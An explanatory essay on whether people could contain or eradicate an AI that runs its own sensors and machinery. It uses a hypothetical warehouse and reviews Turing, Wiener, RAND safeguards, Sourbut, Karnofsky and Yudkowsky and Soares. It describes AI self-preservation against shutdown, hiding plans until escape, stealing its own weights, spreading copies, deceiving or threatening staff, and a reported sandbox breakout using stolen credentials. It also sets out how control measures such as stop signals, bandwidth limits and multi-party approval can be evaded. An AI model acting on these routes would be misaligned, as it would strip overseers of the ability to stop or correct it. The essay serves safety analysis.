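# Can people defeat an AI system that controls its own sensors and machinery?

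## What it would mean to defeat such a system

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems read cameras, radar or other sensors, decide what to do, and operate motors, locks or valves without a person approving each step. Driverless cars and many drones and warehouse robots work this way. Researchers call this field embodied AI. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field's safety problems, limits the term to machines whose learned intelligence runs in a continuous cycle of perceiving, reasoning and acting. This definition excludes factory arms that repeat a fixed program and robots that a person steers remotely.

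People give confident but conflicting answers about whether they could defeat an AI system that did harm or worked against those around it, partly because they have different contests in mind. Slipping past a security robot defeats it in one sense, but making sure that no copy of an AI model ever runs again is a very different job. Specialists lack a common vocabulary too. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, opens with the complaint that policymakers have no shared, usable understanding of what "loss of control" means. In its *Q&A* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, uses the phrase for models that stray so far from their authorised constraints that a human operator can no longer prevent or constrain the results. That definition covers only the operator, but a bystander without a password or an army with aircraft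 might do better or worse.

### The closed loop and what it needs

A boiler on a timer burns for an hour each morning whether the house is cold or warm. Control engineers call this an open loop because the controller gets no information about the result. A thermostat closes the loop by measuring the room's temperature, comparing it with the target, switching the boiler on or off, and measuring again. An AI system that runs its own machinery repeats the same cycle, many times a second in a moving robot, using cameras instead of a thermometer and a learned model instead of a switch.

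The arithmetic is short and explains a good deal about how such machines fail. Call the target *r*, the robot's true position *x*, and the position its sensor reports *y*. The controller acts so as to shrink the error, *r* − *y*. If somebody shoves the robot half a metre off its line, the next reading shows the half metre and the robot steers back. An open-loop machine would carry on half a metre out until it met a shelf. So feedback makes a machine hard to push off course. But the controller only ever has *y* to work with. If the sensor reads too high by a constant *b*, so that *y* = *x* + *b*, the error reaches zero at *x* = *r* − *b*. The robot comes to rest *b* short of the right place, and its own log shows a perfect stop. (A robot with other sensors might catch the mismatch.)

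Feng and colleagues argue that the physical loop separates embodied AI from a chatbot, because physics can amplify a mistake before anything corrects it. A mistake that does no damage when a perception model labels photographs on a server can kill someone when the same model controls a car's brakes.

The system depends on six parts. Sensors supply readings, computation turns them into decisions, and actuators, the parts through which a machine acts on the world, carry the decisions out. All of this needs power, as well as network links if the parts are in different places. The computation also needs the model weights, the file of learned numbers from which an AI model can run on any suitable computer. A system without sensors has no information about its surroundings, one without actuators can observe but not act, and one without power stops once its batteries are empty. Deleting the weights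 file from disk doesn't affect a running copy of the model, or instance, until somebody restarts the machine, because the instance already holds the weights in memory.

Feng and colleagues sort much the same parts into four layers. The bottom layer consists of sensors, actuators, power and low-level wiring, which they describe as the last line of defence against physical harm. The second layer contains the operating system and the software that passes messages between devices. The third contains the programs for perception, planning and control, and the top layer contains the cloud services that train models and send updates to a whole fleet. They also observe that faults rarely stay in the layer where they began. For example, false laser echoes at the bottom can hide an obstacle from the planner two layers up. This spread helps people who try to defeat a robot by deceiving its sensors, but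 it also limits what they can achieve, because the robot can keep moving when it no longer detects an obstacle.

A system can control some of the things it depends on but not others. An AI that opens and shuts a building's doors does not necessarily run the power station, the telephone exchange or the factory that makes spare motors. Much of the disagreement about who would win is over how much the system would depend on things it doesn't control, and for how long.

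### Three scales

AI systems that control their own sensors and machinery vary greatly in size. The smallest is a single robot with an onboard computer, such as a drone that navigates by itself. Everything it needs in the short term, including the model's weights, is in one body, so a single hard blow can destroy it all. Few such robots hold the only copy of their model, though. Many share a model with the rest of a fleet, and the manufacturer may well keep the same weights on its servers.

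A building or plant whose doors, cameras and machines are run by an AI is harder to attack than a drone. Its devices are spread across many rooms, and the AI can detect a person with one device and respond with another, so breaking a camera does not open a locked door. Unlike with a drone, the person may also be inside the system they are fighting.

At the largest scale, instances run in many data centres and act through machines in many places. No single building contains the whole system, and people next to one of its machines may not know where the computation happens. Such a system also depends more on network links than smaller ones do, because its computers and machines can't communicate without them.

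### A warehouse, built two ways

In an imaginary warehouse with no night staff, one AI system runs the ceiling cameras, the electric door locks, two goods lifts and forty battery-powered mobile robots that carry shelves. Each robot has its own small controller that can keep it from hitting things and finish its current trip. The central system controls everything else the robots do.

In the on-site version, the central computer is in a locked room behind the loading bay, with the model weights on its disks and a backup battery underneath. In the remote version, that room contains only a network box. The cameras send their pictures to a data centre several hundred kilometres away, where an instance of the model decides what to do, and the commands return over the same line. The data centre holds the weights and serves other warehouses too.

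A person on the warehouse floor could not tell the on-site AI from the remote one until they cut the network line. The on-site AI would keep running the building, but without contact with the outside. The remote AI would lose control of the building at once, and the robots would finish their trips and stop.

The outcome also depends on who is trying to cut the system off. A lone person, such as a burglar or a worker locked in by mistake, has no password, no key to the computer room and perhaps a hammer, but may only need to get out. The operator, meaning the firm that runs the warehouse, has the keys, the wiring plan and people to send to the fuse board. But it loses money for every hour the warehouse is shut down, which gives it a reason to wait. If the system runs in a remote data centre, the operator must also ask the data centre's owner for help. A state can order the companies that run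 data centres and networks to act, jam radio links by drowning them in noise, and use force. Its orders stop at its border, however, so it needs another government's cooperation to deal with a copy of the weights abroad. If the builders fitted an independent stop, which cuts power or motion without going through the machine's own software, a lone person who can reach the button can do part of the operator's job.

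### Four grades of defeat

Evasion means a person gets what they were after, such as a way out, while the system keeps working. Disabling a machine means one device can no longer sense, move or compute, while the rest of the system carries on. Stopping the system, or containment, means it no longer acts or spreads, although copies may survive. Eradication means removing every copy that a person or program could use to restart the system.

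Achieving one grade of defeat does not guarantee another, and can even undo it. If the locked-in worker keeps out of the cameras' view and reaches a fire door with an ordinary push bar, the evasion is a complete success, but all forty robots are still running. If the worker tips a robot onto its side on the way, one machine is disabled, but the sudden gap in the traffic has probably revealed where the worker is, so the evasion has failed.

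The same act can also reach different grades in the two warehouses:

| Act | Computer on site | Computer in a distant data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding from the cameras | Evasion | Evasion |
| Breaking one robot | One machine disabled | One machine disabled |
| Cutting the network line | None of the four, though no copy can leave by that line | Every machine in the building idle; the system still runs other sites |
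| Cutting the building's mains power | Containment, once the backup battery is flat | Every machine in the building idle; the system still runs other sites |
| Wrecking the computer room | Containment; eradication only if no other copy of the weights exists | The same as cutting the network line |
| Shutting down every instance in the data centre | No effect | Containment, with the weights still on disk |
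| Also erasing every known copy of the weights | Eradication, if the list of copies is complete | Eradication, if the list of copies is complete |

Cutting the mains is the closest thing to what people mean by pulling the plug. In the warehouse where the system runs on site, this stops the system for as long as the power stays off. In the warehouse where it runs remotely, the building goes dark and the system loses forty robots and two lifts, but it keeps running elsewhere. Someone inside might still be unable to get out, because some electric locks release when the power fails and others stay locked.

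The higher grades of defeat are harder to prove. The worker outside the fire door knows at once that the escape worked, and the operator can see that the robots are idle. Eradication can't be observed directly, because it means that no copy is left anywhere. A claim of eradication depends on how thoroughly people have searched, and one forgotten backup would make it false.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) first classifies incidents by whether regaining control would be "extremely costly" or "impossible". Where it would be impossible, the only remedy is to invest beforehand in restricting what an AI could attack. Where it would be extremely costly, Gruetzemacher calls for containment and threat neutralization, with automatic circuit breakers for accidental loss of control and gradually escalating measures for adversarial loss of control.

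How useful the warehouse table is depends on whether the cause is a fault or an adversary. A lift with a software fault makes the same mistake each time, and pulling its fuse solves the problem. An AI that works against the people in the building can use the other lift, or lock the door to the fuse board before anyone gets there. It might also have already sent a copy of its weights out over the network. An action that would contain a fault may therefore disable only one of the machines an adversary controls.

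### The switch and the clock

On 15 May 1951, when few computers existed, Alan Turing discussed switching off thinking machines in a BBC radio talk called "Can Digital Computers Think?" He said that if a machine could think, it might think more intelligently than people do. Even if people could keep the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", he thought the species should feel greatly humbled. Turing mentioned the switch in passing while making a point about human pride, and he didn't argue that it would work, though people sometimes cite the line as a proposal for keeping control. In another talk from about the same year, he said he expected the machines to take control at some stage and that there would be no question of their dying.

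The hardware of 1951 made the concession easy. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, quotes Turing's description of a digital computer as able to replace any machine that takes in data and later prints out results. Such a computer controlled no doors or motors. Maurice Wilkes, who had designed the Cambridge computer EDSAC and gave the last talk in the series, told listeners that the electronic digital computers then in operation could be counted on the fingers of one hand. Jones adds that EDSAC in its early days typically ran for only minutes between failures. A few people with hammers could have destroyed all of these computers within a week.

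Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, addressed the part that Turing had passed over. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) argued against the belief that people can interfere with a machine at any time because they made it. They may react too late, as when a driver sees danger and brakes but has already hit the wall. Human control is itself a feedback loop, and it fails if people can't act or can't sense what is happening. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles and motor nerves, yet can't stand up without signals about where the limbs are. People with a working switch can be in the same position. If a machine handles its incoming data faster than they can follow, Wiener wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

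Speed is only half of the problem, as his own example of a bottle factory shows. The owner programs the factory for maximum output and goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He had time to switch it off but lacked the information that would have made him do so. In the warehouse, a person has perhaps a second to react when a robot swings into an aisle, while a system that has been ordering the wrong stock since spring leaves plenty of time to intervene but gives no warning that anyone needs to.

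Wiener noted that machines that learned to play checkers could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play, and he concluded that they escaped from the completely effective control of their makers. But the programmers had lost only part of their control. They could no longer predict or outplay the machine, but they could still have switched it off in the middle of any game.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the company's checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and, except when it malfunctions, puts out only what people have put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from these by the programmer's rules. In a letter written after very-large-scale chips had arrived,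 Samuel admitted that he still disagreed with Wiener so much that he had trouble writing a satisfactory review of his work.

Samuel's reply doesn't address the problem of timing. The bottle factory follows its owner's instructions exactly, and he is still ruined. Turing had already answered the general argument in his 1951 talk. He agreed that a machine can only do what people order it to do, but said they need not know what the consequences of their orders will be. Samuel's reply is more relevant to whether a machine would resist, since one without purposes of its own would seem to have no reason to stop people from unplugging it. But his wording allows for subsidiary intentions derived from a machine's orders. An AI ordered to keep the warehouse running could derive, by ordinary rules, an intention to keep the power on.

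## The case that people can win

The case that people can win does not depend on Samuel's claim that a machine has no will. Even if the warehouse AI has derived an intention to keep the power on and pursues it skilfully, it needs some means of doing so, such as a lock it can close, a robot it can park in front of the fuse board or an employee it can mislead. Those who expect people to win argue that such means are limited and that people control many of them.

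### Power, cooling, parts and repair

The simplest version of the case starts from hardware. AI models run on chips, which need power and cooling. Fans and power supplies wear out, and somebody has to make and fit new ones. If people do that work, they can refuse to do it. In *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay published by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Roberts, a physicist who moved into AI, complains that extreme AI scenarios concentrate on what is logically possible rather than what is physically possible. Roberts points out that graphics chips come with fans because they give off so much heat. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person, would face the same physical limits on computation.

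Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, applies a similar argument to armies. He writes that data infrastructure relies on land, labour and capital, and that automating war makes armies depend even more on human beings. Sensors can observe and weapons can strike without people, but he thinks people still supply the judgement about goals and values that guides them. He puts the chance of a machine that exceeds people in every cognitive area at close to zero, so he doesn't expect a contest with one, and he doesn't claim that people could unplug a hostile AI. People who think such a contest might happen can still use his list of dependencies.

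However, a system can do a great deal between human judgements. In July 2026, during a security test, OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and used stolen credentials to reach the production systems of the machine-learning company Hugging Face. Advisor Perspectives' *Rogue AI Is a Scary But Fixable Problem* (2026), an opinion article, says the agents took more than 17,000 actions across several unrelated systems. It offers some reassurance by noting that the researchers had switched off the normal safeguards for the test, but the sandbox was still in place and failed to contain the agents. The incident doesn't undermine the hardware argument, because the agents were running on computers that people owned and powered.

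The AI's hardware needs power and spare parts, so people can wait for these to run out, but that can take anywhere from hours to years. A drone that nobody recharges is on the ground within hours. If the mains fail, the on-site warehouse AI lasts as long as its backup battery, and a data centre with generators runs until the fuel is gone. Chips can work for years before they need replacing, which is too long to help someone who is locked in now.

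A system can depend on people without doing what they want. A technician who receives an ordinary work order will replace a failed fan, whether a person or the system wrote it. So the simple version works only if the suppliers know they should stop, agree to stop, and do so before the system finds other suppliers.

### Limits that would hold against any intelligence

Vermeer and Heitzenrater, two researchers at the US think tank RAND, make a more careful case that doesn't assume anyone will react in time. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, they propose building safeguards in advance, based on limits that even a superintelligence couldn't overcome. These limits come from computational complexity (some calculations take too long), information theory (a message can't provide information it doesn't contain) and the manipulation of the physical world (moving matter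 takes time, energy and something to move it with). The researchers offer this as a hypothesis and say that perfect defence may be impossible.

The method comes from security engineering. A primitive is a basic building block, such as a cipher, that rests on physics or mathematics. Protocols define how the primitives interact, and practices keep the protocols usable by people. A threat model specifies exactly what the attacker can do, so "secure" always means secure against an attacker with those capabilities.

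In the RAND proposal's worked example, Alice sends Bob a message and an AI called AIvan tries to read it. AIvan's abilities grow step by step, from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, and Alice and Bob add a layer of protection each time. They move their keys offline, shield their equipment from radio waves, change to ciphers designed to withstand quantum computers, and finally use a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message that they use only once. The table lists what these and the proposal's other safeguards should guarantee, and where each could fail.

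| Safeguard | What it should guarantee | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Keys stored offline | Software on the network cannot read them | Someone carries data across the gap |
| Faraday shielding (a metal enclosure) | Radio signals cannot get in or out | Cables, open doors, people |
| Post-quantum ciphers | Reading the message without the key takes impossibly long | An undiscovered mathematical shortcut |
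| One-time pad | The encrypted text reveals nothing but its length | A stolen or reused key |
| Limited bandwidth | Large files take too long to leave | Short messages still get through |
| Multi-party authorisation | No single person can approve a dangerous act | The same deception fools everyone |
| Shared secret | Too small a group of key-holders learns nothing | Enough key-holders cooperate |

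The one-time pad, a method of encryption, gives people their firmest guarantee. The message is a string of bits *m*, and the key is a random string *k* of the same length. The encrypted text is *c* = *m* ⊕ *k*, where ⊕ means flipping each bit of the message wherever the key has a 1. For any message *m′* of that length, exactly one key, *c* ⊕ *m′*, would have produced *c*. All keys are equally likely, so *c* gives an eavesdropper no reason to prefer one message to another, however intelligent the eavesdropper is.

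Ordinary ciphers use short keys and rely on the time a search would take. A 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, or about 10⁷⁷. At room temperature, an ordinary computer must use at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules for every bit it erases. If it erased one bit per key, trying every key would take roughly 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules, which is the Sun's entire output for about 10²² years. This rules out only a search through all the keys, and nobody has proved that the ciphers in common use can't be broken by a faster method.

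Limiting bandwidth can make it impractically slow to copy a model's weights out of a building. A terabyte of weights is 8 × 10¹² bits, which would take about 250 years to send over a link that carries a thousand bits a second. The same link could send a stolen password in less than a second, so the limit doesn't protect small secrets.

The obvious way for an AI to get around such a protocol is through people, whom Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat as "side channels", or ways to bypass the protocol without breaking it. They argue that persuasion is uncertain and risks exposing the AI that attempts it. If four guards must agree and each independently has a one-in-ten chance of giving in, the AI has a one-in-10,000 chance of success. But the guards may not decide independently, since a forged order from their boss could fool all four at once. In role-played trials more than a decade ago, Eliezer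 Yudkowsky played an AI confined to a box and talked some of his human gatekeepers into letting him out, while others refused. One gatekeeper is therefore too few, but we can't infer from these trials how four would do.

Keeping a stop order secret also doesn't ensure that the robots stop. Suppose the warehouse operator radios the order to them, encrypted with a one-time pad. The AI can't read the order, but if it knows which bit means "stop", it can flip that bit. Other codes let the receiver detect such tampering, but no code can get the order to the motor if the AI jams the radio or controls the software that receives it. Codes protect a stop order only when there is also a physical route to the motor that the AI can't block.

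### When a hard problem is easy enough

Some writers rely more on these limits than Vermeer and Heitzenrater do. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, argues that computational hardness is a more reliable guide than intuitions about intelligence to what AI can and can't do. The objection is that theorems about hardness usually concern the worst case. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, explains that if P ≠ NP, as is usually assumed, no deterministic method can solve every instance of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only moderately with the instance's size. Someone might still solve the particular instance they face, or settle for an approximate answer.

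An AI trying to trap someone in a building doesn't need the perfect route, just as a warehouse robot can do its job without one. Suppose the robot has to visit forty shelves and return to its start. There are about 8 × 10⁴⁷ orders in which to visit them, and finding the shortest round trip, of length *L*, is NP-hard. But a computer can almost instantly find the shortest network of links that connects all the stops. This network is no longer than *L*, because removing one leg from the shortest round trip leaves a path that still connects every stop. By driving along each link once in each direction, the robot visits every shelf and returns to its start after travelling at most 2*L*.

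Ciphers are harder to get around this way because the defender can pick a random key with no pattern to exploit, and a nearly correct key doesn't work. A commenter on the same post accepts that some ciphers might defeat even a superintelligence, but asks why that would matter if it could take apart the computer and its owner. This objection assumes very powerful actuators, but it is fair, because a perfect cipher on the door controller doesn't help if a robot can ram the door.

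Unpredictability also limits a machine less than it seems to. If the error in a pinball's predicted position doubles with each bounce, a millimetre of uncertainty becomes about a metre after ten bounces, and more thinking can't recover the lost precision. In a reply to *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, a reader points out that expert pinball players keep the ball where they can still control it rather than predicting the tenth bounce. Similarly, a closed-loop machine that measures and corrects after each bounce never faces more than one doubling. But it needs accurate measurements, so people have a chance to defeat it by corrupting them.

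The limits of computing also constrain the defenders. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that strict containment is impossible in principle, because it would require simulating a program whose input may be as complex as the state of the world. Their argument builds on Turing's halting problem. If a checker could tell whether any program will ever do harm, it could also tell whether any harmless program P ever finishes. A programmer could write a new program that runs P to the end and then does something harmful. The new program would do harm exactly when P finishes, so checking it for harm would show whether P finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do that.

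The theorem rules out a perfect checker, but people can still cut the power without knowing what the program would have done next. Like the theorems about hardness, it is about all possible programs, so it allows a checker that works on many of them.

### Deception improves too

If a capable machine can get around the limits on calculation by measuring and correcting, people have a strong reason to attack its measurements. *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (Geist, 2023) gives the fullest argument that such attacks would keep working. Geist writes about nuclear forces and the fear that AI will find every mobile missile launcher and submarine. Militaries have long hoped for that ability. In 1996 the head of the US Air Force predicted that it would become possible in the first quarter of the 21st century to track and target anything moving on the surface of the earth.

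*More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a review of the book, sets out Geist's two reasons for doubt. First, data may be false, so a machine needs some theory of which data to discount. More data can't supply that theory, because the new data may be false as well. Second, extra sensors can rule out wrong pictures of the world, but fitting all their readings together takes more and more computation. If each of thirty reports may be true or false, there are more than a billion combinations, and every further report doubles the number.

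Geist thinks AI will help those who hide at least as much as those who seek. Karadeniz (2025), in a review that shares the title of Geist's book, *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes the book's "fog-of-war machines", systems that combine faked images and signals, radar deception and objects built to confuse image classifiers. The methods that might find a submarine are also the best ways to hide one. Lin adds that the hider knows its own equipment and can test a countermeasure against it in private, while the seeker has to plan without knowing how the hider will respond. When radar exposed bombers, air forces jammed it, flew low and dropped chaff (clouds of reflective strips).

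Lin also objects that Geist argues from the worst case, which commanders may never face, and that an approximate picture of the battlefield may be enough to win. A robot guard has an even easier task than a submarine hunter, since it only has to notice one person in a corridor.

The hiders in Geist's book are states with laboratories and years of warning. A trapped warehouse worker has neither, and can't run trials to learn which disguise works. Geist's argument has a bigger problem when people set out to eradicate an AI, because then they are searching and the AI is hiding copies of its weights. The AI knows where it put them and can plant decoys. If Geist is right that hiders have the advantage over seekers, that advantage would help people escape from a machine, but it would also help the machine survive their search.

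### Time to prepare, and how much to protect

Hiders in Geist's account prepare before the war, and the RAND proposal needs preparation just as much. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of Robot Insurgency, an exercise in which participants acted as the senior committee of the US National Security Council and recommended a response to an AI crisis. A common finding of RAND's research on the subject, according to its *Planning and Preparedness*, is that people must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it arrives. For cases where they haven't, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines last resorts such as electromagnetic pulse and a global internet shutdown.

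The speed of AI progress is a serious objection. Engineers have to re-test a safeguard whenever the threat model changes, and hardening a power grid or a water system takes years. If AI abilities jump within months, defenders will be relying on safeguards tested against weaker systems. Some of the proposed safeguards have already failed against human attackers. The Stuxnet worm, for example, crossed an air gap to reach Iranian centrifuges. Vermeer and Heitzenrater answer that each layer uses up the attacker's time, computing power or energy and raises the chance of detection. That answer is reasonable only if the layers are already in place and someone is monitoring them.

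The other objection is that an AI can attack many sites. Suppose the defenders protect 1,000 sites, and an attack on any one of them has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. If the AI attacks each site once and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The odds favored the four guards because the AI had to get past all of them, but here it needs only one success. How much this matters depends on what a single success gives the AI. Control of a weapons laboratory could be much worse than control of one pumping station, which would be a local emergency.

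The case that people can win is therefore strongest where one system depends on a few known supplies and must pass several barriers in a row to keep them, as in the on-site warehouse. To extend the case, its supporters need evidence that people can use equipment they could have with them to deceive machines that compare several sensors, and that people can break machines faster and more cheaply than the system can replace them. A stop has to work even when the machine's software is hostile, and someone has to notice the danger early enough for the stop to help. The safest way to deal with copies is to keep the weights from leaving at all, because once they have spread, people must search for something that may be better at hiding than they are at finding it.

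## The case that people cannot win

Most of those who expect people to lose accept that AIs need electricity. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined the AI company Anthropic, grants in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that people's ability to unplug servers would hinder hostile AIs. But he thinks a large population of AIs would probably find a way to make itself safe from shutdown, and would mostly behave well until then.

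In *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) give a similar answer. The most powerful AIs run in corporate data centres, so switching off your phone does not stop them, and companies are reluctant to switch off a source of revenue. Yudkowsky and Soares write that when companies caught AIs planning to steal their own weights, the companies explained each incident away by calling the model too incompetent to succeed or the test too contrived. They also argue that an AI smarter than any person would know how vulnerable it was, so it would conceal its plans until it could escape. By the time its operators noticed, its code could be running in a rogue state's data centre, or as smaller copies on stolen computers.

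### Six ways to be hard to unplug

Officials at the UK Foreign Office once asked Oliver Sourbut whether people could just unplug an AI that became too dangerous. In *Can't we just unplug it?* (2023), he lists six properties that make a system hard to switch off, without asking why it would want to stay on. Some of his examples, such as floods, banks and weeds, don't want anything. He thinks that enough of any one property could make a system hard to switch off, and the imaginary warehouse could acquire all six.

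Rapidity means that a system gains power faster than people can react. Suppose a faulty update one evening lets the warehouse AI rewrite the robots' controllers. If it finishes by midnight, a manager who arrives at six in the morning to cut the power is too late, because the robots have their own batteries and no longer need the central computer. Sourbut thinks that faster shutdown mechanisms would help only a little and that the main remedy is to anticipate the danger and build cautiously.

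People may find it harder to resist an AI system because they don't notice it gaining power, or because they notice but misjudge what it will do with that power. An operator may know that the AI took over the lifts in March and the fire alarm in June, since somebody approved each change for a sensible reason, and still not foresee how the system will use them. Sourbut notes that observed behaviour can't provide a general guarantee unless people also understand how the algorithm works. A system that will lock the doors on night 1,001 could behave exactly like a safe one for the first thousand nights.

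Engineers deliberately make systems robust. They treat a single point of failure, a part whose loss would bring down the whole system, as a serious design flaw, and they plan for somebody pulling the power supply. But each spare computer is another one that people have to find and disable. If an operator has a 90% chance of disabling any one computer before the system reacts, and the chances are independent, the operator will disable all ten computers only about 35% of the time. Sourbut says it is unclear how to mitigate this problem. The spares also keep the stock moving during an ordinary power cut, so nobody will want to remove them.

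If the warehouse supplies three hospitals, they also depend on the system. The operator, the hospital pharmacists and the worker locked inside may disagree about whether to switch the system off, and anyone who would lose by a shutdown has a reason to resist it. Sourbut expects the first real obstacles to unplugging AI to come from such dependence, perhaps as much from emotional attachment to AI systems as from economic need.

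Defence includes physical barriers, such as a locked door to the fuse board, and threats, such as letting a cold store full of vaccines warm up if anyone touches the mains. Sourbut also counts propaganda and legal protection. A contract that fines the operator for every hour of downtime protects the AI without any physical action.

Sourbut singles out expansionism, meaning replication and growth, because it is a common way to acquire the other five properties. If the number of copies doubles every week, one copy becomes 1,024 after ten weeks, and half of those appear in the last week. People would probably overlook the early copies and be overwhelmed by the later ones. Computer viruses spread without any intelligence, and the warehouse firm might itself spread a successful system by installing it at its other sites. To stop such growth, people have to remove or protect the resources that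 feed it. Otherwise they have to wait for those resources to run out, as with some wildfires, or learn to live with the growth.

Developers have a clear reason to make their systems robust and, while they compete for customers, some reason to make them fast and hard to do without. Sourbut thinks their incentives to build in concealment, defence and replication are more mixed. He expects those properties mostly from later AIs that understand their own situation, though mistakes or malice could produce them sooner.

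### The argument in four premises

These claims combine into an argument about timing:

1. The system foresees that people may try to switch it off.
2. It acts before they do, or hides its aims until it is ready.
3. By then it has copies running where people can't find them or can't reach them.
4. People depend on the system too much to switch off the copies they can reach.

If all four premises hold, a worker might still escape the building or tip over a robot, but people can't contain the system, let alone eradicate it. The last two premises can partly replace each other. A system that people can't do without has less need for secret copies, and a system with enough secret copies can survive the loss of the ones people know about.

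A model trained on a wide range of text will have learned that people switch off machines that misbehave, so it needs little ability to foresee a shutdown in general. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, points out that developers also train AI on the practices defenders use to detect malicious behaviour, and compares this to giving an adversary the war plans. Predicting a particular raid on a particular night would take much more ability, but a system can start preparing without that prediction.

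On the second premise, an AI could well need superhuman ability to act first and win, but it might not need it to hide. In a July 2025 interview from 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky suggested that an AI's best strategy might be to do nothing wrong. It would be helpful and honest, people would put it in charge of more and more, and those who suspected it would have little convincing evidence. Every copy would have to behave, however, because a single copy caught misbehaving could expose the rest.

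Karnofsky's 2022 essay bears mainly on the third premise. He argues that human-level ability would be enough if there were many copies. He assumes that training such an AI takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The computing power used for training could run the AI for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year each, more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces. He adapted the figures from a report by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra and calls the example simplified.

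Having many copies would not be enough to protect the AIs. Karnofsky accepts that if their hostility became obvious, people could attack or shut down the few areas that hold most of the servers. The AIs would therefore need an "AI headquarters", somewhere to run servers and build equipment without interference. Human allies might rent it for them, or the AIs might use a company's own machines and fake the signs of normal work. A gang of skilled human criminals could attempt either, so this premise doesn't strictly depend on superhuman ability, though it does depend on people overlooking a very large operation.

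The fourth premise depends on wide deployment rather than intelligence. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* (2023), a forum post, argues that ordinary drones, viruses and robots would be enough to defeat humanity. The hard part for an AI would be automating the economy so that it could do without human workers, and people would help with that because it would be profitable. Ajeya Cotra describes a later stage, at which every country relies wholly on an automated military and AI systems could trivially take over. One reader of the forum post objects that people have an obvious way to prevent the defeat it describes, which is to keep control of dangerous machinery such as robot factories and armed drones.

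People are not yet that dependent. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence* notes that third-party data centres host nearly all current AIs, so shutting down a data centre would be effective. In 2026 a government got Anthropic to turn models off, according to joeward1995's blog post *Someone just pressed the off switch on the future*. joeward1995 complains that Britain had staked its economy on technology that another country could withdraw by letter. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and worked to restore the models. The shutdown worked, but the company immediately had a reason to reverse it, and its models were not hiding or resisting.

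### Why threats might not work

People who can't disarm an opponent may still be able to deter it. Suppose a state would gain *B* from an attack and lose *C* if punished, and the probability of punishment is *p*. The state has reason to hold back if *pC* is greater than *B*. Generous and colleagues worry that AI could make cyberattacks and slow-acting biological weapons hard to trace, which would reduce *p*. If a rogue AI has copies elsewhere, it loses little when one data centre is bombed, so *C* is small as well. Generous and colleagues also doubt that such a system would share a state's incentives. Sanctions and legal liability have little effect on something without a bank account or a body to imprison, and they think even physical force may lose its effect once the AI has secured its own computing power and energy.

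Nuclear deterrence doesn't carry over easily to a rogue AI, because it works by threatening the people who hold the weapons, and a rogue AI may have no government behind it to threaten. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a former UK Defence Secretary calls a nuclear weapon an instrument rather than an agent, and points out that it can't resist being shut down.

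However, the argument is hard to reconcile with the first premise. A system that foresees a shutdown and plans around it can also foresee a punishment. Generous and colleagues describe it as self-preserving, so it has something to lose. A better reason to doubt deterrence is that people may have little to threaten the system with and nothing to offer it. Deterrence also relies on a promise to leave the system alone if it behaves well. If the developers will erase it whatever it does, it loses nothing by attacking. The on-site warehouse AI with no copies elsewhere is easier to deter, provided it believes that the operator will wreck the computer room if it attacks and leave it running if it doesn't.

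Karnofsky imagines that an AI's headquarters could acquire enough weapons and human allies to make governments hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries. Generous and colleagues say an uncontrollable AI may be unlikely in the near term, but they want dedicated teams and resources in place before one appears.

### Ability assumed rather than shown

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, objects that intelligence is not the same as power. Yudkowsky and Soares's book tells the story of Sable, an AI that steals its own weights, gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic, but because this is a story, Yudkowsky and Soares decide whether each step works. Kraus sees the obstacles Sable faces as places where people could strengthen their defences, and he finds the human characters implausibly passive. Sable can solve the Riemann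 hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, yet its developers do no real safety testing, and intelligence agencies that detect its cyberattacks blame human hackers.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern military. The riders would lose even if nobody could say beforehand which weapon would hit them. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands the details of an AI's plan. But we know the cavalry would lose because we know what modern weapons do, and nobody has comparable knowledge of a superintelligence. The comparison assumes the gap in strength that Kraus questions.

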